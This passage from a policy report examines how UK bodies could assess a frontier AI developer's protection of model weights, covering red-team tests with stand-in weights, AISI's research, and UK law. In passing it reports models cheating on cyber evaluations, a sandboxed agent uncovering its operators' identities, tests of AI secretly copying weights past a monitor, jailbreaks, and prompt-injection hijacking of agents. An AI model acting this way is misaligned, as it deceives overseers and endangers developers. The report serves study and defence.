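Suppose Harrow Lane has fixed the faults in its CAF grades and wants to know whether a skilled team could take a complete copy of its weights. The first job is to write the rules of engagement. A control group of a few senior people would know about the test but keep it from the security team. For such exercises, Deloitte recommends confidential briefings for the control group, a written record of any change to the objectives, and an exit plan for both success and failure. Harrow Lane would add a list of things the testers must never touch, such as customers' conversations, and a way for either side to stop the test immediately. If the testers found traces of a real intruder, they would have to stop and report it.

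The cloud provider must also agree, because it owns the machines and an attack on them without its consent could be a crime under computer misuse law. It may refuse any test that could affect its other customers. Harrow Lane would then need machines reserved for the test and configured exactly like the ones in service.

#### Stand-ins for the real weights

The testers should never hold the real weights, since a copy on a testing firm's computer would itself be a leak. The NCSC already bars CHECK testers from removing sensitive data from a customer's network, except what goes into the report. Harrow Lane could instead create a stand-in, a file of the same size and format that the company encrypts, stores and logs exactly as it does the real weights. A file of random numbers would be enough to test storage and backups. A test of the machines that answer customers' requests needs a stand-in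 that runs, so the company might use a full-sized model trained only briefly. The staff who look after the file should think it is genuine, or they may treat it differently.

At least one attempt should continue until the whole file has been copied out, even though this adds weeks to the test. Copying out a small part does not show that the whole file could be stolen, because a security team that missed a short transfer might easily have caught a long one. Under the 10-megabit cap from the CAF example, one per cent of the file would leave the network in about four and a half hours, while the whole file would take 18 days.

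Harrow Lane could use the same stand-in to test for tampering. The testers would try to change an agreed, harmless part of it, and the control group would see whether the company's checks detected the change before the altered copy went into service.

#### Insiders, buildings and time

Testers can't bribe or threaten employees as real spies can. The company can instead simulate a disloyal employee by asking a volunteer to follow the testers' instructions, or by giving a tester a normal job title and account. It could repeat the exercise with two volunteers to learn how many people would have to collude. Before trying to enter an office or data centre, the testers need the building owner's permission and a letter that guards can verify by phone, so that nobody gets hurt or arrested.

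The hardest part of a state attack to imitate is its length. A state agency can spend a year or more attacking one company, and few companies would pay testers to work that long. Companies usually make up for this by giving the testers some help. If the testers have no account by an agreed date, the control group gives them one, and the report records this. Harrow Lane could plan the whole test as a series of starting points.

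| Starting point | What it represents | What the testers try to do |
|---|---|---|
| No access | An outside attacker | Get any kind of foothold |
| A researcher's account | A recruited employee or a stolen login | Reach a machine that holds the stand-in |
| A visitor's pass to the data centre | A contractor working for a spy agency | Reach the hardware |
| An administrator's session | An attacker who has beaten most of the defences | Get a complete copy out unnoticed |

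If money is short, Harrow Lane should spend it on the last row. A patient state will probably get a foothold eventually, so it matters more whether the remaining defences hold after that.

The testers would need to understand AI clusters and hold security clearances, and few people are likely to do both. DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, a government study of the industry, described red-team work as still dependent on manual effort by specialists, though AI models may already be changing that. Testers who didn't use AI models would also be easier to defend against than real attackers, who have no reason to avoid them. But testers who used another developer's hosted model would send details of Harrow Lane's network to a competitor. An open model running on the testing firm's own machines would avoid this.

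Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ, whom Muncaster quotes on CyAS, says that teams must repeat an attack after fixing a weakness and adapt their tests as systems change. If a company keeps rebuilding its clusters, some of the machines tested last year may no longer exist.

### What a failed attack proves

If the testers get the stand-in out, Harrow Lane knows that at least one route works and can close it. If they fail, the result is much harder to interpret. teiss' *Getting Red Teaming right* warns that an immature organisation may treat a single failed line of attack as conclusive evidence that its defence is robust.

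Simple arithmetic shows how weak that evidence is. Suppose that one in five serious attempts on Harrow Lane would succeed, independently of the others. The company would have an 80% chance of passing a single test and a 51% chance of passing three in a row, but an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Harrow Lane would need to pass 14 tests in a row to produce a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring at that success rate, and no company is likely to pay for 14 full simulations. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and defenders may notice them.

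The calculation also assumes that the attacker is no more capable than the testers. A leading state may have a stock of flaws nobody else has discovered, agents inside a supplier, or the power to threaten an employee's family. No commercial test can reproduce all of this, however long it lasts.

A better approach is to test each layer of defence as if the others had already failed. Testers might start with an administrator's session and still be unable to get the stand-in past a hardware cap on outgoing traffic. A state that reached the same position through an unknown flaw would face the same cap, so Harrow Lane would learn something about its defences against states even if the testers are not state attackers. The state might still have a way to defeat the cap, which is one reason to have several independent layers. A government that wanted evidence about state attackers would learn more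 from several narrow tests of this kind than from one attempt to break in from outside.

### Classified knowledge and who would use it

Public reports cover only the state attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so a scenario based on them could leave out the most important methods. As part of GCHQ, the NCSC may know which foreign agencies are interested in AI companies, which suppliers they go through and how they avoid detection. It could use this knowledge to tell testers where to look and companies which of their untested assumptions are dangerous.

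Using secret techniques in a test could expose them, because an attack on a live network can leave traces in logs that the company's staff, its suppliers or a real intruder might find. GCHQ would have little reason to risk revealing a flaw unknown to the software's maker in a test of Harrow Lane, when it could use the flaw to gather intelligence or have the maker fix it. The NCSC would use fewer resources and take less risk by writing a scenario with the secret details removed, or by briefing a few testers with a higher clearance than SC. The testers could then simulate the effect of a secret technique by starting with the access it would have given them.

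NCSC staff could in principle carry out the whole test, but none of the four schemes works that way. The agency already trusts private firms to deal with state attackers in a related field, incident response. CREST says firms at the "enhanced" level of the NCSC's incident response scheme have shown that they can help organisations likely to face targeted attacks by state-backed groups. A similar upper tier of CyAS, with access to classified briefings, seems the most realistic way to test a developer at SL4. Private firms can hire people with the intelligence background that RAND wants at that level.

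Under this arrangement, the customer would choose the firm and set the scope of the test. A government that wanted to rely on the result would need a say in both decisions and access to the full report. It would also need advice about AI, because neither testing firms nor the NCSC specialise in judging whether a stand-in behaves enough like a frontier model, or whether an altered model could have gone into service unnoticed. The government's specialists in how models behave work at AISI.

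## The AI Security Institute: its renaming and what it tests

The "security" in AISI's name mainly means protecting the public from what people might do with AI, or from what AI might do by itself, though the name can suggest that the institute inspects the security of AI companies. AISI has published a great deal about what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and much less about how developers should protect themselves from theft.

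### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks he had in mind: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It does not list the theft of a model from its developer.

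AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on the NCSC's expertise.

The government also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the department was dealing with those matters elsewhere, for example through a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. Kyle argued that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the country could not benefit from AI without reducing the risks. Unlike the press release, the letter also said that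 harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The trade press read the change as a retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would turn from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the government was shifting from "safety" towards "national security".

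Kyle had said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. AISI's publications mostly support both statements. Its first published test results, in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. After the renaming, AISI published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, and why models flatter their users. These later studies are not about cybersecurity or crime in the ordinary sense, so the renaming seems to have changed AISI's public image more than its research.

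Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made a criticism more relevant to assessing developers. Khlaaf saw the defence partnership as a turn towards the military use of frontier AI, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear systems that were not ready, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit in the same department ran that partnership, but AISI also has close relationships with developers and describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs".

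As a partner, AISI can do useful research, and companies have reason to be open with it. That relationship would be harder to maintain if AISI had to tell ministers that a developer's defences were poor, because AISI would still depend on goodwill for access to the developer's next model.

### What models can do

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, science with both beneficial and harmful uses, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and influence over people. By then, AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse alone. These are quick to run on a new model, but they often fail to show the most a skilled attacker could do with it. AISI therefore also uses "expert probing", in which AI and hacking specialists work with a model to find the limit of its abilities and how little human help it needs.

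In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI tests models before and after release, and that its findings inform policy and daily dealings with developers and national security partners.

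Some of the tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a series of steps. In one study, AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks from beginning to end. AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

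AISI found that models did better when it let them use more computing power. An assessor who used AI agents to simulate an attack on a developer would therefore underestimate a well-funded attacker if the agents had little computing power. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the assessor would have to check how the agents had reached their target before telling the developer that its defences had failed.

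Some of AISI's capability tests concern the theft of model weights. Its research agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to secretly copy out a model's weights while it does a legitimate job and another model monitors it for misconduct. AISI also planned to test whether an AI could insert flaws into a developer's code that weakened the protection of its weights, without human reviewers noticing. In another kind of planned test, an AI would attack simulated copies of a developer's systems, possibly with several levels of protection for the weights.

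These tests are about developer security, but AISI would still be measuring the model. Suppose it found that a new model could steal weights from a simulated network with SL2 protections but not from one with SL3 protections. The result would show every developer that SL2 was no longer enough against an attacker with that model, but it would not show whether Harrow Lane, or any real company, had reached SL3.

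### Safeguard tests and agreements with developers

The word "security" is also confusing in AISI's work on safeguards. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post AISI published in September 2025, describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. "Model security" here means the strength of the protections against misuse. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, looked for ways round these protections and told the companies what they had found. Both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which made the search more thorough than an outsider's would have been.

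AISI's testers try to get past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the separate filters that detect such requests, including early versions of the filters Anthropic uses. They also examine services that let customers train a model further, because a customer might use them to weaken the model's refusals. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. AISI also tests the internal monitoring that frontier companies use on their own AI systems.

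*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. This is a good record for a three-year-old body, though the vulnerabilities were in the models, not in the companies' own networks.

AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is about research. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two organisations had worked together for two years, including on testing models, before they signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2025. The memorandum provides for shared data and ideas and for joint publications. The first joint topics were how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong aims, and how AI affects economic activity. Neither topic would give AISI's staff access to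 the company's security arrangements, although regular contact could make a later request for access less surprising.

Kyle's letter told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI can test open models without their makers' help, and it and CAISI have jointly assessed the hacking skills of one, Kimi K3. Assessing a developer's security is different, because nobody can lawfully examine a company's servers from the inside without the company's cooperation or a legal power.

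### The joint programme on protecting weights

On 29 January 2026, the government announced a joint research programme of DSIT, AISI and the NCSC, which is the official UK work closest to developer security. In its call for information, the government listed four threats: theft of models, exposure of sensitive data, tampering or disruption, and harm to security systems caused by a developer's own AI agents. It also proposed eight research areas. Work in several of them would give an assessor more reliable evidence than a company's description of its own systems.

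#### Proof of what a machine is running

Attestation is a way for a computer to prove which software it is running. As the computer starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. A security chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that stays inside the chip. Another computer then checks the signature and compares the list with the approved versions. Officials want attestation to cover everything in an AI system, from the hardware to the model weights and the software for AI agents.

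An assessor at Harrow Lane could then request a signed report from every machine in the cluster and pick out any that differed from the approved design. The fingerprint of the weights would show whether anyone had altered them since the company's approval. The checks could also run every day, so unlike a GovAssure review, they would keep up with a cluster that the company keeps rebuilding.

However, the approved software might still contain a flaw, and the reports are only as trustworthy as the chips that sign them. Attestation also works only on machines that the assessor knows about, so a forgotten server with a copy of the weights would send no report.

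#### Protection while the weights are in use

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a processor works on it. In a common design, data stays encrypted in the machine's memory, and the processor decrypts it only within a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. This would help fill the CAF's gap on data in use.

An assessor could test whether an administrator can read the weights by giving testers an administrator's session on a machine holding a stand-in model. The assessor would also need to check which machines can obtain the decryption key. If the company releases the key only to machines that have passed attestation, an attacker cannot get it simply by setting up another server.

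The method cannot yet be trusted against every attacker. Officials said it needed better protection against side channels, which are clues such as the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. A patient attacker can sometimes use these to work out secret data without reading it directly. A state agency is more likely than a criminal gang to have the skill for this, so a test by ordinary penetration testers might make the method look more secure than it is.

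#### Gateways between trusted and less trusted systems

Cross-domain solutions are devices that control what passes between networks with different levels of trust, such as a secret government network and an ordinary one. An AI company could put one between the machines that hold its model weights and everything else. The device might let customers' questions in and short passages of text out, and block any other kind of file.

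An assessor who knew all traffic went through such a gateway could concentrate on it. Testers could try to send a stand-in out through it, whole or in small pieces disguised as ordinary answers. The assessor would still have to confirm there was no other way out, such as a forgotten maintenance connection.

The government wants to know how to adapt the gateway technology while keeping it fast enough for a busy service. This is probably easier for a chatbot, because its answers are small. Researchers move large files and often change their tools, so a gateway strict enough to prevent theft could also block much of their work.

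#### Making a stolen copy useless

The programme also covers what officials call "digital rights management", after the technology that film companies use against piracy. A streaming service sends out an encrypted film that only approved devices can play. A developer could likewise keep its weights encrypted and give the key only to approved machines. The assessor tests this by taking the encrypted stand-in to an unapproved machine and checking whether it runs.

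Film piracy also shows the method's weakness. The picture has to appear on a screen eventually, and people copy it there. Weights are similarly exposed once a computer decrypts them, so a developer would have to combine this method with confidential computing.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a commercial project outside the UK programme that gives some idea of how mature the technology is. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not evidence from real chips. The system may work well on real hardware, but an assessor could not give a developer much credit for it based on that demonstration.

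#### The other topics and the planned pilots

The government describes the remaining four areas in less detail. One is monitoring the very fast links that join AI chips, machines and storage within a cluster. An assessor could start a large transfer across those links and see whether anyone noticed. Another is better records of what happens across a whole AI system, which would help investigators after a break-in. The last two are cryptography that reduces the exposure of sensitive data, and defences against people who learn a model's secrets by sending it queries.

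The government asked for responses by 28 February 2026 and said it would use them to refine its priorities and plan pilots in a controlled environment. It said it might publish a short summary of the responses without naming respondents, but did not commit to publishing the results of the pilots. Officials also asked who would buy the new protections and how much investment the threats justified, which suggests they expected developers to adopt the protections voluntarily.

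A successful pilot would show that a protection can work, but not that Harrow Lane had installed it properly or had no unprotected copy elsewhere. The programme would become useful to an assessor later, if developers adopted the technology and let someone outside the company check the evidence it produces.

### AISI's advice on best practice

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, addresses developers' conduct more directly. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the prime minister committed to work towards principles and standards so that companies develop the most capable AI systems "securely and with appropriate transparency". AISI expects to play a key part in this work.

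AISI acted because AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and because risks were now emerging earlier, during development. This change of emphasis is useful for protecting weights, because standards for the development period could cover them from the moment they become valuable. The ETSI standard, by contrast, requires an assessment only before release.

"Developed securely" can mean at least two things: that a company protects its models from outside attackers, or that it stops its own AI agents from misusing the systems they work on. Some measures, such as strict limits on who and what can reach the weights, would help with both. But close monitoring of AI agents does little to stop a bribed employee, so a standard that concentrated on agents could leave a developer vulnerable to theft.

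AISI says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort whose results could later inform formal technical standards. As with the CAF, someone else would have to set targets for developers and check whether they met them. But a detailed and widely accepted account of good practice would make both easier, particularly if it included the missing measures on copying weights out.

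### Could AISI assess a developer's security?

None of AISI's published work appears to be a security assessment of a developer. AISI published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and late October 2026, and their summaries describe tests of models, safeguards and monitoring, as well as research tools and partnerships. None describes AISI examining how a company controls its staff accounts, protects its buildings or stores its weights. AISI keeps some of its methods and research aims secret, so it may have assessed developers confidentially, but a confidential review would give the public no evidence about any developer.

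The nearest published examples concern AISI's own systems. In July 2026 its engineers described using frontier models to look for wrongly configured settings on their research platform. In an earlier exercise, they put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. These were real security tests with embarrassing results, and AISI deserves some credit for publishing them. But the staff were examining a platform they had built and knew well, and they did not have to satisfy a company's lawyers or a cloud provider.

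| Part of a security assessment | AISI's published experience |
|---|---|
| Judging how much harm a stolen model could do | Extensive |
| Making a realistic stand-in, or recognising a model that somebody has altered | Close knowledge of how models behave; research with Anthropic on planting hidden behaviour through training data |
| Attacking a network with AI agents | Many tests on simulated networks |
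| Attacking a live corporate network | None apparent; exercises on its own platform |
| Checking staff vetting, buildings and suppliers | None apparent |

AISI has unusual experience. It could answer the questions about stand-ins and altered models that testing firms usually lack the expertise to answer. It could also advise on how much the latest models would help an attacker, including models the public cannot yet use. AISI says on its website that some of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they probably know how a lab works day to day and where people take short cuts. The assessor would need rules for cases where these staff had to judge a former employer.

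AISI lacks experience in ordinary security work that established firms do every day. It could recruit people with that experience, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than the private sector and warn against overstretching its technical staff. AISI has also relied on the NCSC for its own protection, tightening its controls with the agency's support after an incident in its cyber testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It would make more sense for AISI to advise on an assessment led by the NCSC or an approved firm than to build a second team of network attackers.

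Even that might need a decision by ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI would go beyond its remit as a research body if it helped private firms become trusted evaluators of AI, and judging a developer's defences is at least as far from research. AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models, and its current tests rely on their goodwill. A developer that welcomes AISI's advice on safeguards could still refuse to let anyone from the government look at its servers, unless an existing law obliges it to give them access.

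## What UK law lets the agencies do

No UK law in force on 6 December 2026 gives the NCSC or AISI a right to test a frontier developer's defences. Existing laws do give related powers to regulators of essential services, who can order security tests, and to ministers, who can attach security conditions to a takeover. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is near the end of its passage through Parliament, would bring more companies under regulation and let ministers give them orders in an emergency.

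| Law | When it applies | Who it reaches | Does it permit a security test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Services Act 1994 | GCHQ considers advice or help appropriate | Any organisation, in the UK or abroad | Only with consent |
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Ministers approve a warrant, mainly for national security or serious crime | Intelligence targets | It permits secret intrusion to gather information |
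| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A change of control may threaten national security | The parties to the deal | Yes, as a condition |
| NIS Regulations 2018 | At any time, to check compliance | Essential services and some digital services | Yes, by a regulator's inspector |
| The bill's power to direct | A compromise, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk | Companies regulated under the NIS regime | Probably, if a direction requires it |
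| The bill's AI agent clause | A compromise may stem from loss of oversight or control of an AI agent | Depends on later regulations | If later regulations provide for it |

### The legal basis of GCHQ and AISI

The NCSC relies on GCHQ's legal powers because it has no statute of its own. Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ an intelligence function and a separate function to give advice and assistance, including on "matters relating to the protection of information". Parliament originally limited this help to the armed forces, the government and organisations chosen under arrangements made by the prime minister. It widened the section in 2016, so GCHQ can now also help other organisations and the general public, in the UK or elsewhere, where GCHQ considers this appropriate.

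So if Harrow Lane, the fictional London developer, asked the NCSC to review its defences, the NCSC could lawfully agree. It could do the same for a company in California. "Assistance" is probably broad enough to include a simulated attack requested by the company. But the section does not oblige a company to accept advice, hand over documents or let anyone into a building. GCHQ also decides whether to help, so a developer could not insist on an assessment.

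AISI has even less basis in statute. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and no Act of Parliament sets out its functions. Ministers do not need a statute to employ researchers, sign contracts or ask companies questions, since a private person could do all of these. These powers are enough for AISI to test models that developers choose to share. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), described weeks of work with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. Narayan would have had less need to negotiate if the law had guaranteed that access.

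### Testing without consent

Anyone who knowingly accesses a company's computers without authority commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Act has no general exemption for well-meaning testers or civil servants. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison, and a tester who recklessly impairs a system faces up to ten years.

Under the Act, consent must come from somebody entitled to control the kind of access in question. Harrow Lane's chief executive could authorise an attack on the company's staff accounts but not on the software that its cloud provider uses to manage the machines. A letter of authority should therefore list the systems, their owners and the dates of the test. The Act also preserves powers of inspection and search under other laws, so a regulator's inspector acting within those powers does not need the company's permission.

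GCHQ can lawfully break into computers without the owner's consent, but only for intelligence purposes. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state can issue a warrant for "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking by the state, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The warrant must be proportionate and necessary on a ground such as national security or serious crime.

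A minister might argue that a secret attack on an AI lab would reveal weaknesses that threaten national security, but would also have to consider whether a less intrusive method, such as asking the company, would work. The Act's testing warrants are for testing the agencies' own hacking abilities. The Act also makes unauthorised disclosure of a warrant an offence, so officials would find it hard to use the results to reassure customers or to make the company fix its weaknesses. A developer that discovered the operation would be unlikely to cooperate with the NCSC again.

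### Conditions on deals

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can examine deals in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. Buying more than 25% of a company's shares or voting rights counts as gaining control, and acquiring material influence over its policy can also count. Ministers can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect it creates a risk to national security. They can then block it, undo it or impose conditions that are necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk.

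Suppose a foreign investor wanted to buy 30% of Harrow Lane. Ministers could require the company to keep its weights away from the investor's staff and to commission a simulated attack every year from a firm approved by the NCSC. They could also appoint someone to supervise compliance. A company that broke the order could be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

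But the condition has to address a risk that arises from the deal. If Harrow Lane's defences were already weak and the investor made them no worse, ministers would struggle to justify a general programme of testing. Ministers could never use this power on a developer that grew without a change of control. They normally have at most five years to call in a deal that nobody told them about.

The Act also covers assets, including software, algorithms and other valuable information. Model weights very probably qualify. The government might therefore be able to review a deal that gave another company the right to run a copy of Harrow Lane's weights, even if no shares changed hands. That would be a good time to impose security conditions, since every extra copy needs protection.

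### The NIS Regulations

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 are, according to the NCSC, the UK's only cross-sector cyber security legislation. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told MPs on 6 January that the regulations cover operators of essential services such as energy, water and hospitals, and some digital services, such as online search engines. They also cover cloud computing services and online marketplaces. Telecoms operators have a separate security law.

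A regulated person must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems behind its service. The Regulations define security to include the confidentiality of data as well as its availability, so stealing a file can count as a security failure even if the service keeps running.

The inspection powers are strong. An inspector can enter business premises, examine documents, take statements, and run security tests or direct the company to run them. The regulator can use its own staff or appoint someone else, so it could presumably appoint a firm from an NCSC scheme and have AISI advise on the models. The maximum fine is £17 million. For companies the regime covers, these powers are the nearest thing in current law to a power to assess developer security.

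Ministers have never presented the bill as covering frontier AI developers. When an MP asked Murray about the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, Murray replied that such private companies were outside the bill and should take their own security seriously. By default, companies that train AI models are outside it too.

However, part of a developer's business arguably falls within the Regulations already. They define a cloud computing service as one that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Businesses that pay to use a model over the internet share the developer's machines and take as much capacity as they need, which seems close to that definition. The Information Commissioner, who supervises digital services, does not appear to have said publicly that any AI lab is a cloud provider on this basis. A lab could also argue that it sells answers rather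 than computing resources.

Even if the argument succeeded, the duty would cover only the systems behind the service. That would include the weights of released models. The weights of a newer, unreleased model would be a more attractive target, but they might be held on a research cluster with no connection to any service.

The Information Commissioner can also audit how a company protects personal data, under the Data Protection Act 2018. This power applies to developers that operate in the UK, because they hold many customers' conversations. An audit might find shared passwords or poor monitoring that also put the model's weights at risk. But the Commissioner would be looking for risks to people's data, so a lab could pass while leaving a research copy of its weights badly protected.

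### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

As of 6 December 2026, none of the bill was law, and the two Houses had not agreed a final text. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords debated its principles on 14 July and began committee work on 1 September, according to the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords agreed the AI agent clause on 26 October. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider Commons amendments on 7 December.

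#### Data centres and managed service providers

The bill would make large data centres essential services. As introduced, it set the threshold at 1 megawatt of "rated IT load" (the electrical power available for computing equipment) for most sites, and 10 megawatts for sites that a company runs purely for itself. Training a frontier model takes far more than 10 megawatts, so a developer could hardly avoid the regime by training in its own British data centre.

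The new duty would apply mainly to the building. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's briefing, describes a data centre as the structure that houses the equipment and its electricity, cooling and security systems. An inspector could check who enters the building, which matters for model weights because someone with physical access can remove a disk or attach a device. The duty would not obviously extend to a tenant's servers.

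The bill would cover medium and large managed service providers, which are firms that look after other organisations' IT, for instance by running a help desk. In July, a minister told the Lords that such firms have "deep access into their customers' systems", according to Westminster Brief. AI developers now sell agents that can install software and change settings on a customer's network. A developer that ran such a service under contract might qualify as a managed service provider, whereas one that only answers questions through a chatbot does not manage anyone's IT.

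This reading depends on the final definition. An amendment listed by UK Parliament would limit the category to services that need privileged access, such as the ability to change a system's configuration. That would exclude ordinary advice and help desks, but an agent with administrator rights could still be covered.

#### Critical suppliers

A regulator could also designate individual companies as critical suppliers. As introduced, the bill allowed this only if the company supplied a regulated organisation directly and relied on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems also had to be capable of disrupting the regulated service, and the disruption had to be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. Murray gave the examples of key suppliers to water companies, grid operators and air traffic control, and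 said secondary legislation would set out their duties.

Narayan told MPs in committee that the provisions would allow regulators to bring smaller providers into scope, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). A small AI company could therefore become a critical supplier if a hospital or grid operator depended on its model.

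#### Reports of incidents

Under the present rules, an electricity company must report an incident if it significantly affects supply. Business Quarter says the bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security, even if they cause no immediate disruption. A regulated company could then have to report a theft of model weights, even though its customers would notice nothing. The company would have 24 hours to give a first notice and 72 hours to send a fuller report, and the NCSC would receive both.

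These reports would improve the NCSC's knowledge of real attacks, but a company can only report a theft it has discovered. A developer with patchy logs, like Harrow Lane, might not discover one.

#### The power to direct

The bill would also let a secretary of state direct a regulated company to take or stop an action. The UK government's factsheet *Power to direct regulated entities*, last updated in March 2026, lists two conditions. A compromise of a relevant system, or the threat of one, must create a risk to national security, and the direction must be necessary and proportionate. The factsheet describes the power as a response to "imminent or live threats".

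In the government's example, officials believe that a hostile state has hidden in the network of an essential service. The minister could order the operator to check whether the intruder is there and remove it. If an AI company were regulated, a similar order might require it to search the machines that hold its weights. If intelligence showed that a foreign agency planned to steal the weights, it might also be proportionate to order an urgent test of the defences around them.

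A routine yearly assessment would be much harder to justify, because it responds to a general danger rather than a particular compromise or threat. Ministers could stretch "threat" to cover foreign spies' constant interest in AI labs, but a company could seek judicial review of such a direction.

The minister would normally have to consult the company first and send Parliament a copy of the direction afterwards, with exceptions for national security. A regulator could gather evidence of compliance and, in some circumstances, inspect premises. The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction would be £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, with up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. Refusing to provide information could cost up to £10 million, or £50,000 a day.

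These details may have changed since March. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would reword the bill's description of the power to refer to directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

### The AI agent clause

In the same October statement, Narayan said that the government was considering how to strengthen the NIS regime against AI cyber risks and loss of control. The minister's examples included reporting near misses and making sure that people could properly understand AI incidents. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them recurring.

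The trigger is a compromise that may stem from the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Because of the word "may", investigators would not have to prove the cause before acting. This low bar makes sense because they often need access to a company's records to discover what an agent did.

But the trigger is a poor match for most ways of stealing weights. If a spy bribed one of Harrow Lane's administrators to copy the weights, the clause would not apply because no AI agent would be involved. It would probably also not apply if a criminal used an AI agent to break in, because the agent would be doing what its controller wanted. However, if Harrow Lane's own coding agent copied the weights to an outside server while trying to finish a task, the company would clearly have lost control of it.

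Hijacking is harder to classify. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might then send the attacker its login details. Harrow Lane would have lost control of its agent, but a person would have gained that control, and the agent would still be following instructions. A definition that excluded such cases would omit one of the more likely ways an outsider could use a lab's own agents against it.

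Ministers would have to make regulations before anyone could carry out inspections under the clause. Those regulations could create powers of inspection and testing, with penalties for companies that refuse. Telecompaper says the government will consult industry. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations like these but cannot amend them, so MPs and peers would have less control over the details than they have over a bill.

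The clause's effect would depend largely on definitions it leaves open. A narrow definition of an agent might exclude a chatbot that runs a little code, while a broad one might include ordinary automation that few people would call AI. Ministers would also have to decide when a company has lost "oversight", including whether a lab that keeps full logs but rarely reads them still has it.

"Testing" is ambiguous too. Regulations might let officials test whether an agent tends to exceed its instructions, which is a test of the model and close to AISI's present work. They might instead let officials test the network from which an agent escaped. Only the second kind of test would examine the company's own defences, and it might be limited to the systems involved in the incident. Protecting weights would require the power to test before anything had gone wrong.

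### Could a foreign developer become a critical supplier?

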